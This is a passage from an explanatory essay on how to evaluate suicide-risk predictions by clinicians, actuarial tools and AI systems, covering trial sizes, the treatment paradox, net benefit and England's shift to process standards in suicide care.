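Experts in other fields have done better. Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, showed 171 neuroscientists pairs of abstracts, one real and one with its findings altered. The neuroscientists picked the real one 63% of the time and the language models 81%. The models did much worse when they saw only the edited sentences, so they were using the background and methods as well as any odd wording in the edits. In social science, *Large language models can predict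 results of social science experiments* found GPT-4 about as accurate as pooled human forecasts on 469 effects, although it overestimated their size.

Experts with low average accuracy may also be able to tell which of their predictions to trust. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) contains 405 questions about recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology, many of which required a number or a written answer. Experts were right about 20% of the time and the models 14% to 26%. But the experts also rated how predictable each result was without running the experiment, and they were right about 80% of the time on the results they rated most predictable and about 5% on those they rated least predictable. The models' accuracy stayed at about 20% whatever rating they gave. A laboratory could therefore act on the experts' confident predictions and test the rest, but it couldn't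 use the models in this way.

The newest results are mixed. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had models predict the effect of 269 changes to machine-learning programs. Claude Opus 5.5 correctly predicted whether the change would help or hurt 82% of the time, but underestimated large effects. They did not test people. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5.4 was right only 49% of the time about whether a described advance would happen by a given date. It was right only 50% of the time on events from before its training ended, which it might have read about, so the questions may measure something other than foresight.

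### Too few attempts to count

Suicide prediction lacks most of the conditions that make these tests work, including frequent outcomes. Evaluators need about 100 suicide attempts to measure a tool's sensitivity to within ten percentage points. At the attempt rate among Mass General Brigham's outpatients, getting that many means following about 80,000 people for 90 days.

Finding out whether a tool prevents attempts takes even more people. Suppose researchers compare two equal groups, one with the tool and one without. They accept a 5% risk of declaring a difference when there is none, and want an 80% chance of detecting a real one. Each group then needs about this many people:

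n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the outcome rates without and with the tool, and 7.85 follows from the two error rates. If 0.22% of patients normally attempt suicide and the tool reduces this by 20%, to 0.176%, each group needs about 160,000 people. The table gives the number needed to detect the same reduction from other starting rates.

| Outcome | Rate without the tool | People per group |
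|---|---|---|
| Suicidal thoughts (invented rate) | 10% | 3,200 |
| Attempt within 90 days, emergency patients | 2.40% | 14,000 |
| Suicide within a year of psychiatric discharge | 0.5% | 70,000 |
| Attempt, example in the text | 0.22% | 160,000 |
| Suicide within a year, general population | 0.01% | 3.5 million |

### Correct warnings that look false

Unlike a forecast of car deliveries, a suicide warning is supposed to change what happens. Suppose a tool flags 1,000 people, of whom 100 would attempt suicide without help. The hospital helps everyone flagged and prevents half of the attempts. The records then show 50 attempts, so the tool's measured PPV is 5% instead of 10%. In this treatment paradox, a correct warning looks false in the data because it led to help that prevented the outcome.

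Measured sensitivity also falls when the tool's warnings lead to effective treatment. If the tool missed another 50 people who attempted suicide, its sensitivity without treatment would be 100 out of 150, or 67%. With treatment, it appears to be 50 out of 100, or 50%.

The distortion was probably small in past studies of clinicians, but it grows as care improves, so hospitals with the best care will have the most misleading data.

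Retraining a model on such data can be dangerous. Rich Caruana and colleagues described an example in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). A model trained on hospital records had learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than those without it. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the hospitals had sent these patients straight to intensive care, where most recovered. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have sent home some of the patients who most needed care. A suicide-risk model could likewise learn to stop flagging the people whom its own warnings had protected.

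Evaluators can avoid the paradox by running a new tool silently, recording its predictions without showing them to staff. This is easy to defend while nobody knows whether the tool works, but it becomes harder as evidence accumulates that it does, because staff may send a patient home when the evaluators have good reason to think that patient is in danger.

### Outcomes under the decision taken

A related problem, which researchers call selective labels, arises when a decision determines which outcomes anyone can observe. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues studied it in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), using bail decisions in New York City. A judge decides whether to jail a defendant until trial partly by predicting whether the defendant would come back to court. The court later learns whether a released defendant comes back, but nobody learns whether a jailed defendant would have.

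An algorithm that would have released some of those jailed defendants is therefore hard to score. Evaluators could assume that the jailed defendants would have behaved like released defendants with similar records, but the judge may have jailed them because of something not in the records, such as their behaviour in the courtroom.

Kleinberg and colleagues got around part of the problem by comparing lenient and strict judges, whom defendants came before more or less by chance. The researchers took the defendants whom lenient judges had released, whose behaviour was known, and had the algorithm choose which of them to jail until the share jailed matched a strict judge's. They could then compare the results with the strict judge's without guessing how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. From simulations that required some assumptions about jailed defendants, they estimated that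 the algorithm could reduce crime, mainly failure to appear in court, by up to 25% without jailing more people.

Hospitals have a similar problem. If a psychiatrist admits a patient, nobody learns what the patient would have done at home, so an AI that advised discharge cannot be scored on that case. Differences between doctors might help here too, if patients see whoever is on duty and some doctors admit many more than others. But these doctors may also differ in how well they treat patients, which would distort the comparison. The same problem arises in every chatbot conversation, because the developer sees how the user reacts to the reply that was sent but not how the user would have reacted to a different one.

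### Missing records and substitute outcomes

Even outcomes that evaluators could observe are often missing from the records. In the Mass General Brigham study, a "low risk" prediction would have counted as correct even if the patient took an overdose, recovered without medical care and told nobody.

If attempts are missing from the records at random, the measured PPV is too low but the measured sensitivity is about right. They probably aren't missing at random, because staff pay more attention to patients whom a tool has flagged. Suppose 100 patients attempt suicide and the tool had flagged 60 of them. Because of follow-up calls, the hospital learns of 80% of the attempts by flagged patients, but only 40% of the others. It records 48 attempts by flagged patients and 16 by the rest, so it calculates a sensitivity of 75% when the true figure is 60%.

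Researchers can also measure an outcome more common than suicide, such as suicidal thoughts. If a tenth of patients report them, a trial needs only about 3,200 people per group. But suicidal thoughts are weakly related to suicide, so a tool could reduce them without preventing any deaths. A tool that prompts doctors to ask about suicide will also uncover more suicidal thoughts, so it could appear harmful when it is working as intended.

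### Trials of using the tool

A hospital mainly needs to know whether patients do better when staff use a tool, and a randomised trial can test this without establishing whether each warning was correct. Suppose the 1,000 flagged people in the earlier example are in one half of a trial. In the other half, the tool flags 1,000 similar people but nobody sees the warnings, and 100 of those people attempt suicide. The trial shows that the tool and the help that followed halved the number of attempts, even though the lower PPV in the treated group makes the tool look as if it has become less accurate.

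Randomisation also solves most of the selective-labels problem, because researchers can observe outcomes under both policies. Unrecorded suicide attempts matter less if they are equally common in both groups. Because suicide is rare, most trials are still far too small to detect an effect on it.

*Randomized Controlled Comparative Effectiveness Trial of Risk Model-Guided Clinical Decision Support* (Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues, 2024) describes what the researchers believed was the first trial of a statistical suicide-risk model in clinical practice. It covered 596 visits to three neurology clinics over six months, all by patients whom the model classified as high-risk. Doctors got an alert that interrupted them in about half the visits and a passive alert that was easier to ignore in the rest. They decided to screen for suicide risk after 42% of the interruptive alerts and 4% of the passive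 ones.

The doctors did not always follow through. The records contained a risk assessment for 63 of the 289 visits with an interruptive alert (22%) and for 11 of the 307 other visits (4%). This is strong evidence that interrupting doctors changes what they do. The trial provides no evidence about the effect on suicide, because the records showed no suicidal thoughts or attempts in either group. Both groups had the model, so the trial compared two ways of delivering its warnings and did not test whether having the model helps.

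A trial across three American health systems, with an expected enrolment of 394,000 patients, is large enough to look for an effect on suicide attempts (Kaiser Permanente, *Implementation of Suicide Risk Models in Health Systems*, registry entry NCT06060535). Every clinic starts without the suicide risk model, and the clinics adopt it in a random order (Stumbo, Hooker and colleagues, 2025, *Study protocol for a stepped-wedge, randomized controlled trial*). Researchers will measure suicide attempts per 1,000 visits, 90 and 180 days after a visit at which the model identified a patient, and compare them with the rate before adoption. The registry listed no results in early 2026.

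The random order matters because suicide rates, staffing and record-keeping change over the years. If every clinic adopted the model on the same day, researchers could not separate its effect from these changes. Staggering the rollout also means that no clinic has to go without the model permanently.

If attempts do not fall, the result alone won't show why. The model may have flagged the wrong people, the clinicians may have ignored it, or the help may not have worked. Even a tool that predicts well can fail such a trial if the clinic has little to offer the people flagged. The researchers also plan to measure whether clinicians used the model and completed risk assessments, which should narrow down the explanation.

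### What an AI company could measure

A large chatbot company could easily find enough people for a trial. Roughly 1.2 million ChatGPT users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a week. If 1% of them would attempt suicide within 90 days, a trial of a change that prevents a fifth of these attempts would need about 35,000 people per group. One week's users could fill both groups even if only 6% agreed to take part.

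The company sees the conversation but not what happens afterward. A user who never returns may have recovered, changed to another chatbot or died. Finding out would require follow-up surveys or access to health records, and the company should get the user's consent for either. It should ask in advance, because someone in the middle of a crisis can't properly consider whether to join a research study. Independent researchers could match conversations to health records so that the company never sees its users' medical files.

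Some experiments would be wrong even with consent, such as withholding a crisis line from users the system had flagged to see how many would attempt suicide. But the company could randomise users between two replies when clinicians consider both acceptable and don't know which is better. The psychiatrists' dispute over AI reminders is a good candidate for such a trial. The company could also introduce a new feature, such as alerts to a trusted contact, to regions in random order, as the three health systems are doing with their clinics.

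Surveys would miss many people in serious danger because they may not answer. The company would also need staff ready to respond when an answer shows that a user intends to die, as the Harvard researchers had when they telephoned participants. An independent ethics board could decide in advance what signs of harm from one version would stop a trial.

Without surveys or health records, the company could measure only what happens in the app, such as whether a user tapped the crisis number or said they had called a friend. These are substitute outcomes, and time spent chatting is a particularly bad one. A suicidal person may talk for longer because the chatbot is helping, or because it has replaced friends who could help more, and the company may profit in both cases.

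## Actuarial tools as the standard of comparison

An AI's score on real outcomes means little without another forecaster's score for comparison. A forecaster who gives everyone the base rate is easy to beat, and clinicians in an emergency department are not much harder. An actuarial tool, which is a fixed statistical rule fitted to past outcomes, is a more demanding comparison. Such tools are inexpensive to run, and psychologists have known since the 1950s that these tools usually predict at least as well as experts.

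### How a tool is built

Simon and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting Suicide Attempts and Suicide Deaths Following Outpatient Visits*, used records of almost 20 million clinic visits in seven American health systems, all either to mental health specialists or to primary care doctors who recorded a mental health diagnosis. The researchers first defined the outcome as self-harm, or an injury or poisoning of unclear intent, recorded within 90 days of a visit. They built separate models for suicide deaths.

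They then listed 149 yes-or-no facts from up to five years of each patient's records, such as whether the patient had attempted suicide in the past year or filled a prescription for an antidepressant in the past three months. Another 164 items combined facts, for example an earlier attempt together with a diagnosis of schizophrenia. A computer gave each item a weight, b, in a formula of this kind:

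log odds of an attempt = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Each x is 1 if the fact is true of the patient and 0 if it isn't. Because the weights add up to give the logarithm of the odds, each true fact multiplies the odds. Suppose a patient with none of the facts has odds of 1 to 500, a recent attempt multiplies the odds by four, and depression and drug abuse each double them. A patient with all three has odds of 16 to 500, a risk of about 3%.

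With 313 items, some will match the outcome by luck. The fitting method therefore penalised large weights, which removed weak items by pushing their weights to zero. For attempts after specialist visits, 94 items remained.

The researchers had set aside 35% of the visits to test the result. Among the specialist visits in the top 0.5% of scores, the model predicted that 13.0% would be followed by an attempt, and 12.7% were. The AUC was 0.85. The same person could appear in both parts of the data because the researchers divided it by visit, not by patient, which made this an easier test than a new hospital would be. They recommend testing the model in other health systems before using it widely.

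Finally, somebody has to choose a threshold. The 5% of specialist visits with the highest scores accounted for 43% of the attempts, and 5.4% of those visits were followed by an attempt. Flagging the top quarter instead would catch 79% of attempts, but only 2% of the flagged visits would be followed by one.

### Why a rule can beat the people who supply its facts

Most of the model's inputs come from clinicians, who made the diagnoses and chose the treatments. Simon and colleagues say that most mental health providers would know its predictors well, and that the model simply combines many clinicians' judgements consistently.

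In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies in which experts and a statistical rule had predicted the same thing, such as success in training or whether a prisoner would break parole. In nearly all of them, the rule did as well as the experts or better. William Grove and colleagues made the same comparison across 136 studies in *Clinical versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000). The rules were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the method of analysis, the rules were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, and the experts were substantially better in 6% to 16%. In the rest, the two were about equally accurate. The experts' experience made no clear difference, and they did worse relative to the rules when they had information from an interview.

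A rule can predict better than an expert because it is applied consistently and because it can be fitted to the correct answers. Lewis Goldberg's *Man versus Model of Man* (1970) makes it possible to separate these advantages. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists had read the personality-test profiles of 861 psychiatric patients and judged whether each was psychotic or neurotic. For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a simple rule to predict that psychologist's judgements, without using the patients' actual diagnoses. The psychologists' judgements had an average correlation of 0.28 with those diagnoses, compared with 0.31 for the rules.

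The imitations did better because they were consistent. A psychologist may weigh the same test score differently on Monday and on Friday, and a rule can't. If a judge's departures from their own rule are pure noise, then:

judge's accuracy = rule's accuracy × judge's consistency

Accuracy here is the correlation with the outcome, and consistency is the correlation between the judge's ratings and the rule. If a judge's rule has an accuracy of 0.40 and the judge follows it with a consistency of 0.80, the judge's accuracy is only 0.32.

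The larger advantage comes from fitting the rule to the right answers. On the same patients, a rule fitted to the diagnoses instead of the psychologists' judgements reached 0.46 on new cases. An AI trained on psychiatrists' verdicts is like Goldberg's imitations of the psychologists. It can be a little better than the psychiatrists because it is more consistent, but it keeps any wrong weights they all give to the evidence.

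The weights in an actuarial formula often matter little. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), Robyn Dawes described an admissions committee at the University of Oregon whose ratings of applicants had a correlation of 0.19 with the faculty's later ratings of the same students. An equally weighted sum of each applicant's test score, earlier grades and college quality had a correlation of 0.48. Weights fitted to the data reached only 0.38 on new cases, because there were too few students to estimate them well. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the committee, since it covers only admitted students, whose ratings were all fairly high.

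Equal weights work because changing the weights has little effect on the total. If the best rule gives one fact twice the weight of another and the two facts are unrelated, totals from an equal-weight rule still have a correlation of 0.95 with totals from the best rule. If the facts have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, this rises to 0.98. The most important steps are choosing relevant facts and knowing whether each one raises or lowers the prediction.

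### The evidence on suicide

Few of the studies in these comparisons were about suicide, where the advantage of a rule is less certain. Corke, Mullin and colleagues (2021), in *Meta-analysis of the strength of exploratory suicide prediction models*, pooled 102 ways of predicting suicide, covering 20 million people and about 107,000 deaths. The odds of suicide were 11.6 times as high for people classed as high-risk by machine-learning models as for other people, and 4.7 times as high for those classed as high-risk by clinical judgement.

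At these ratios, if each method wrongly flagged 5% of the people who did not die by suicide, the machine-learning models would correctly flag 38% of those who did, and the clinicians 20%.

The difference was not statistically significant. Only ten samples used clinical judgement, and the confidence intervals for the odds ratios were wide, from 6.0 to 22.3 for machine learning and from 2.1 to 10.9 for clinicians. A rough calculation from those intervals suggests the models' odds ratio could be anywhere from slightly lower than the clinicians' to seven times as high. So the result doesn't establish that the models are better or that the two are equally good.

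The comparison also favours the models. Corke and colleagues included only models tested on the same deaths they were fitted to, an advantage the clinicians did not have. Such models usually do worse on new patients. Some of the machine-learning studies also counted visits instead of people, which gives extra weight to patients who come often. Simon and colleagues did the same, and each attempt in their data followed an average of nearly four counted visits.

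More direct comparisons favour statistical tools more clearly. At Mass General Brigham, a model fitted to clinicians' assessment forms predicted suicide attempts better than the clinicians' ratings in every setting. In *Risks and benefits of probabilistic suicide risk tools*, Fazel, Runeson and colleagues cite a study of patients seen after self-harm in which the clinicians' AUC over 12 months was 0.54. Their own tool for such patients, OxSATS, uses 11 routine facts and had an AUC of about 0.77 in a separate group of patients, though nobody has tested OxSATS and clinicians on the same patients.

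Dawes's finding about crude rules also seems to hold for suicide. Among the models in Corke's meta-analysis that did not use machine learning, those with two or three risk factors did as well as those with more. *Complex modeling with detailed temporal predictors* reports that a more complex model with finer detail about timing did not improve prediction from health records. Even a single question can identify much of the risk. Simon and colleagues had earlier studied a question from a depression questionnaire about how often the patient has thoughts of death or self-harm. The 6% of patients who answered "more than half the days" or "nearly every day" accounted for 35% of suicide attempts and deaths. The full model's top 5% accounted for 43% of attempts.

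A later review by Spittal and colleagues is less encouraging. Across the 53 machine-learning studies they pooled, the AUC ranged from 0.69 to 0.93, depending on the outcome and study design. The 0.93 comes from case-control studies, which compare people known to have harmed themselves with a separately chosen group who have not. Some of these groups were healthy people, who are easy to tell apart from patients in crisis. In studies that followed a whole population, the AUC was 0.80 for self-harm and 0.69 for suicide. Only three of the 53 studies had a low risk of bias.

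The PPVs calculated earlier for a likelihood ratio of ten ranged from 0.1% to 66%, depending on the base rate. Spittal and colleagues warn that even the higher ones are optimistic, because they cover a whole year. After psychiatric discharge, 6.5% of patients harm themselves within a year but only 2.1% within four weeks, when a warning would be most useful. At the four-week rate, even a tool with a likelihood ratio of 20, twice what current tools achieve, would have a PPV of 30%.

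### Should a score decide who gets care?

Spittal and colleagues conclude that these tools should not be used to screen patients or to decide who gets treatment. Most people flagged would receive help they may not need, while more than half of those who later harm themselves or die would be classified as low-risk. The researchers would rather assess every patient's needs and offer effective aftercare to everyone treated for self-harm. *Using Administrative Data to Predict Suicide After Psychiatric Hospitalization* describes critics' related worry that a low score might falsely reassure clinicians and lead them to deny treatment to someone who needs it.

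The figure for missed cases depends partly on the review's method. When a study reported several thresholds, Spittal and colleagues used the one that flagged the top 5%. A tool limited to flagging one person in twenty will often miss half the cases. The same tool catches more when it is allowed to flag more people, as Simon's does when it flags the top quarter.

In *How accurate are suicide risk prediction models?*, Whiting and Fazel (2019) had already answered three reviews with similar conclusions, one of them co-written by Spittal. Whiting and Fazel argue that no PPV is too low in itself, because whether it is too low depends on what action follows the prediction. Doctors consider prescribing statins, which lower cholesterol, to people with a 7.5% chance of a heart attack or stroke in the next ten years. More than 90 of every 100 people treated at that level of risk would have had neither,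 even without the drug, but few people call this a failure of prediction.

Another objection is that the reviews never compared the tools with clinicians, who face the same low base rates. In a national survey of psychiatric services in England and Wales, clinicians had judged more than three-quarters of the people who died by suicide to be at low or no risk at their last contact. Without knowing how many of the surviving patients the clinicians had rated high-risk, nobody can tell whether a tool that flagged the same number of patients would have done better.

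Whiting and Fazel's third argument is that a tool is useful for ruling people out, because its negative predictive value is high, meaning that nearly everyone classed as low-risk comes to no harm. That is weak evidence when harm is rare. In Simon's data, 99.6% of the specialist visits below the top 5% were not followed by an attempt, compared with 99.4% of all visits. Better evidence is that the lower-scoring half of visits accounted for only 8% of attempts.

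Showing that clinicians forecast badly does not refute Spittal and colleagues, because they want to stop allocating care by risk altogether rather than choose between two ways of estimating it. Whiting and Fazel reply that services have to ration care somehow, and that offering psychological therapy to everyone who self-harms is not currently feasible. Much of the dispute is therefore about money. A hospital that can afford good aftercare for all its self-harm patients has little need of a score to choose between them. Where the money is lacking, someone's estimate of risk will probably influence the choice, even if it is never recorded.

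The psychiatrists Alastair Cockburn and Matthew Large reopened the argument in 2025 with a critique that used invented patients to show how OxSATS might go wrong. In one case, a service gives older men priority over younger women because their predicted risk is higher. *The ethics of probabilistic suicide risk prediction models* replies that this confuses a prediction with a decision. The prediction should be accurate, but a service may still decide to help a younger woman first, because treatment could save more years of life or because the service has neglected women in the past. The distinction is sound, but a busy clinic may turn a score into a cut-off without discussing such reasons. The reply accepts that this could happen and says researchers should find out how clinicians actually use the tool.

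Both sides have little evidence about what happens when hospitals use these tools. England's guideline body, NICE, advises against using them to predict suicide or repeated self-harm. *Clinical guidelines on self-harm and suicide prevention* (Seyedsalehi and Fazel, 2026) reports that the evidence review behind that advice included only two studies, both of which compared the forecasts of different kinds of clinician. But Seyedsalehi and Fazel say hospitals should not adopt a tool until researchers have tested it on new patients and measured its effects on care. Fazel helped develop OxSATS and several similar tools, so he has a stake in whether hospitals use them.

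### Net benefit

Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2024), in *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models*, recommend judging a tool by its net benefit, which builds the consequences of a flag into the score. Suppose that helping someone who would otherwise attempt suicide does an amount of good B, and that the same intervention does an amount of harm H to someone who would not. If a person's risk is p, intervening is worthwhile when pB is greater than (1 − p)H. The two are equal at a threshold risk, t, where:

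t / (1 − t) = H / B

Choosing a threshold of 2% therefore means accepting up to 49 unnecessary interventions for each necessary one. A threshold of 10% means accepting nine. With n people, of whom the tool correctly flags TP (true positives) and wrongly flags FP (false positives):

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t)

Flagging the top 5% of specialist visits in Simon's data produces 50 flags per 1,000 visits, of which 2.7 are correct and 47.3 are false alarms. At a threshold of 2%, each false alarm counts as 1/49 of a correct flag, so the false alarms subtract about 1.0. The net benefit is 1.7 per 1,000 visits, which is as good as finding 1.7 people in danger without any false alarms. At a threshold of 10%, each false alarm counts as 1/9 of a correct flag, so they subtract about 5.3. The net benefit is then −2.6, and the hospital would do better to flag nobody.

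The table compares different cut-offs with the simple policies of flagging nobody and flagging everyone.

| Visits flagged | Net benefit per 1,000 visits, threshold 2% | Net benefit per 1,000 visits, threshold 10% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Top 0.5% | 0.55 | 0.15 |
| Top 1% | 0.86 | 0.04 |
| Top 5% | 1.73 | −2.56 |
| All | −14.1 | −104 |

With a stricter cut-off, the tool is just worth using at a threshold of 10%, but it then finds few of the people in danger. If a hospital required a 50% risk before detaining someone, none of these groups would come close, since even the top 0.5% had an observed risk of 12.7%. A score that doesn't justify detaining someone can still justify a phone call. *Complex modeling with detailed temporal predictors* likewise rules out relying on such models for involuntary psychiatric holds, but not for low-risk help.

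A 2% threshold is realistic for a mild intervention. The health systems in Simon's study already recommended a structured risk assessment for patients whose questionnaire answers implied a 90-day risk of 2% to 3%. The researchers suggest a similar assessment when the model's estimate exceeds 5%. Above 10%, they suggest a safety plan and advice on keeping dangerous items out of reach.

The formula gives a positive net benefit exactly when the PPV is higher than the threshold. Spittal and colleagues are therefore right that the PPV matters a great deal, but Whiting and Fazel are also right that nobody can call it too low without saying what the flag is for.

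Seyedsalehi and Fazel cite an economic study of American primary care that calculated the PPV a tool would need to be cost-effective. For predicting suicide attempts, the threshold was 0.8% if flagged patients received a safety plan with follow-up calls and 1.7% if they received a course of cognitive behavioural therapy. The top 5% of Simon's primary care visits by risk score had a PPV of 2.5%, above both thresholds. The comparison is rough because all of Simon's patients had a mental health diagnosis. Spittal and colleagues accept that such programmes might be cost-effective but object that many people who could have benefited would score too low to be offered them.

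Net benefit still does not measure lives saved. The threshold depends on how well the intervention works, which is often unknown, and reasonable people may choose different thresholds for the same phone call. Evaluators should therefore report net benefit over a range of thresholds.

### What an AI has to beat

People overseeing an AI can use an actuarial tool mainly as a simple baseline. Suppose a company's AI predicts suicide attempts among emergency patients with an AUC of 0.70. At Mass General Brigham, clinicians scored 0.60, so the company could truthfully advertise that its AI outperforms them. But a statistical model that used only the clinicians' forms scored 0.76, so a hospital that compared the AI only with its clinicians would buy the less accurate product.

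A fair test gives the AI and the tool the same patients and lets each flag the same number, before anyone knows the outcomes. Suppose 100 of the patients later attempt suicide, and the tool had flagged 43 of them and the AI 50. Only the patients on whom they differ help show which is better. If the AI alone flagged 20 and the tool alone flagged 13, the difference is 7, with a standard error of about √(20 + 13), or 5.7, so it could easily be luck. With ten times as many patients and the same proportions, the difference would be almost four standard errors.

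If the AI predicts better than the actuarial tool, the evaluators should find out why. The AI may have had the doctors' notes, while the tool had only diagnosis codes. That extra information would be a good reason to use the AI, but not evidence that it reasons better than a formula. The evaluators can also add the AI's estimate to the tool as another weighted input and check whether predictions for new patients improve. If they don't, the estimate adds no useful information to what the tool already uses.

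A complicated system may be only slightly better than a simple one. In heart surgery, where hospitals have long used risk scores, *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice* found that researchers seldom calculate the net benefit of machine learning. A large comparison that did calculate it found only a modest advantage over the established score.

Developers should judge both the AI and the tool by actual outcomes, rather than treat the tool's scores as the correct answers. An AI graded on agreement with a tool would be rewarded for copying the tool's mistakes, just as one graded on agreement with a psychiatrist would be rewarded for copying the psychiatrist's.

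A chatbot company also lacks the medical records that Simon's model needs. It could instead build a crude tool that gives one point for each relevant fact a user mentions, such as a plan, an earlier attempt or pills within reach. Dawes's results suggest that equal weights would be a reasonable start when there are too few known outcomes to fit better ones. The company would still need outcomes to test the tool, but far fewer than it would need to fit dozens of weights. The tool would give the company a low-cost way to check whether an expensive AI monitor predicts better than a count of three or four facts.

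### Old records, changing clinics and missing causes

An actuarial tool can only use recorded information. The data for Simon's model came from visits between 2009 and 2015, and patients had answered the question about suicidal thoughts at only 5% to 10% of them. The records leave out bereavement, job loss and the end of a relationship. The model also doesn't cover people with no recent mental health diagnosis or treatment, who make up a third to half of those who attempt or die by suicide.

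Gaps in the records can make a tool unfair as well as inaccurate. Someone who distrusts doctors or cannot afford them will have few recorded diagnoses, so they may get a low score even if they are in great danger. *Complex modeling with detailed temporal predictors* found no difference in its model's accuracy between demographic groups, but the estimates for some groups were too uncertain to rule one out. It adds that a flag can harm some groups more than others, for instance if it leads to a police visit.

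Tools also go out of date, which statisticians call drift. If better care halved the number of attempts, a group to which the tool gives a 5% risk would have a true risk of about 2.5%. The AUC could stay the same even though every predicted probability was twice the true risk. A hospital that calls patients above 3% would then call many people whose true risk was below 3%. Someone has to compare the predictions with new outcomes regularly and refit the tool, because outperforming a neglected tool is weak evidence that an AI predicts well.

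Actuarial tools also don't explain what causes suicide. A recent prescription for a benzodiazepine, a type of sedative, raises the score in Simon's model, but the researchers think it is more likely a sign of danger than a cause of it, so taking the drug away might not help. Some of the weights may be due to chance. Corke and colleagues found that some models included being married as a risk factor and others included not being married.

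A hospital that uses risk to decide whom to treat may not choose the patients who would benefit most. Krishnadas, Leighton and Jones (2026) criticise other researchers for confusing a ranking by risk with treatment based on causes. Suppose a hospital has one place in therapy, which would reduce one patient's risk of attempting suicide from 10% to 9% or another's from 4% to 2%. The second patient's risk would fall by twice as many percentage points, but a tool that ranks people by risk would give the place to the first.

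## Process standards in suicide care

Ranking patients by risk doesn't settle what a hospital should do for each of them. England's health service now tells its mental health staff not to rank suicidal patients. Staff should instead follow a process standard, which means taking the same basic steps with every suicidal patient, whatever outcome the staff expect.

### From risk categories to needs

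NICE's *Self-harm* (2022), a guideline on caring for people who have harmed themselves, begins its section on risk with four prohibitions. Two bar staff from using "risk assessment tools and scales" to predict suicide or repeated self-harm, or to decide who gets treatment or who goes home. The other two bar "global risk stratification into low, medium or high risk" for the same purposes, which also rules out a psychiatrist's own rating made without a tool.

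Instead, staff should ask what the person needs and how to keep them safe. A mental health professional should also write a risk formulation, an account of what endangers this particular person and what protects them.

The committee that wrote the guideline considered the tools inaccurate. It also feared that a label makes risk look fixed, so that staff miss new dangers. Its members had seen services refuse treatment to patients who were not labelled "high risk". NICE's *Evidence review for risk assessment and formulation* (2022) found no study that compared patients who had a risk assessment with patients who had none, so the prohibitions rest mostly on the committee's experience. The committee decided not to call for more research, partly because it thought new evidence was unlikely to change practice. Seyedsalehi and Fazel reasonably object to such definitive advice on so little evidence.

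NHS England's *Staying safe from suicide* (2025) more bluntly calls the continued use of risk categories "unacceptable" and says they persist partly because of a myth that they protect staff from legal liability. Its main evidence, as described earlier, is that clinicians had rated most of the patients who died by suicide as low or no risk (80%, by its count).

The ratings could still be informative. If clinicians had rated only 5% of patients as higher risk, and those patients accounted for the other 20% of deaths, their death rate would be almost five times that of the other patients. But making care depend on the rating is dangerous, because four out of five of the people who died could have missed out on that care.

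Clinicians and hospitals are under some pressure to make the change. *Letter to Education Providers and Members of Psychological Professions Workforce Stakeholder Group* (2023) asked professional bodies and training courses to tell their members and students to follow NICE guidance. NHS England now wants hospitals to remove risk categories from their record systems. Coroners can issue a formal warning when they find a practice that endangers future patients. The Royal College of Psychiatrists' *New NHSE suicide guidance will "greatly benefit vulnerable people" says RCPsych* (2025) welcomed the move away from "tick-box risk assessments", though the psychiatrist it quotes had contributed to the guidance.

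Spittal and colleagues recommend that hospital staff assess and respond to the needs of every patient treated for self-harm, find and treat the risk factors that can be changed, and provide aftercare that studies have shown to work. They say therapies such as cognitive behavioural therapy help these patients even when patients are not selected by risk. Spittal and colleagues agree with NHS England, but two of the group, Nav Kapur and Keith Hawton, did much of the research on which NHS England based its guidance, so the agreement is not independent support.

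### One contact, step by step

Suppose a man comes to an emergency department after an overdose. He lost his job in the spring and has been drinking heavily. Under the English guidance, a mental health professional should see him in private, without waiting for his medical treatment to finish.

She asks him directly about suicide. NHS England suggests saying that many people think about ending their lives, then asking whether he has. It warns against "You're not feeling suicidal, are you?", which makes it hard to say yes. Asking openly does not give people the idea, and they are often relieved to be asked.

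She then assesses his needs by asking why he took the overdose, what has changed recently, what he is dreading and whom he trusts. She might write in her formulation that he is in most danger when he drinks alone after a letter from the bank, and that he is close to his sister. Unlike a rating of "moderate risk", each part of the formulation suggests an action, such as arranging alcohol treatment or debt advice.

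The clinician and the patient write a safety plan together, and the patient keeps it. The usual format, devised by the psychologists Barbara Stanley and Gregory Brown, has six parts: his warning signs, things he can do by himself, people and places that distract him, people he can ask for help, professionals and crisis lines, and ways to make his surroundings safer.

To reduce his access to means, she asks what he took and whether he has more at home. They agree that his sister will return the rest to a pharmacy, and his doctor limits new prescriptions to a week's supply. Finally, someone follows up with him, for which NICE sets a limit of 48 hours if staff still have concerns about his safety. NICE also recommends a course of therapy, typically four to ten sessions.

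| Step | What an auditor can check in the record | What an auditor usually can't check |
|---|---|---|
| Ask directly | A note of the question and his answer | Whether he felt able to answer honestly |
| Assess needs | The assessment, its time, and a response to each need | Whether he gave the real reason for the overdose |
| Write a safety plan | A dated plan with all six parts | Whether he helped write it and would use it |
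| Reduce access to means | What he has at home, who will remove it, and the size of prescriptions | Whether his sister removed the pills |
| Follow up | The date and time of each contact | Whether the contact helped him |

An auditor can check most of the items in the middle column within days, but has to wait 90 days to score a 90-day forecast. NHS England also wants records with more narrative and fewer tick boxes, which should make them more useful to the next clinician but slower to audit.

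Some prediction remains, because staff who decide whether they "still have concerns" are making a short-term forecast. NHS England advises them to tell colleagues how worried they are and over what period, for example "very concerned about their safety today". This could be seen as "high risk" in other words, but it is about today and is meant to prompt action, and a patient who causes less concern still gets an assessment.

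### Where a step gets its authority

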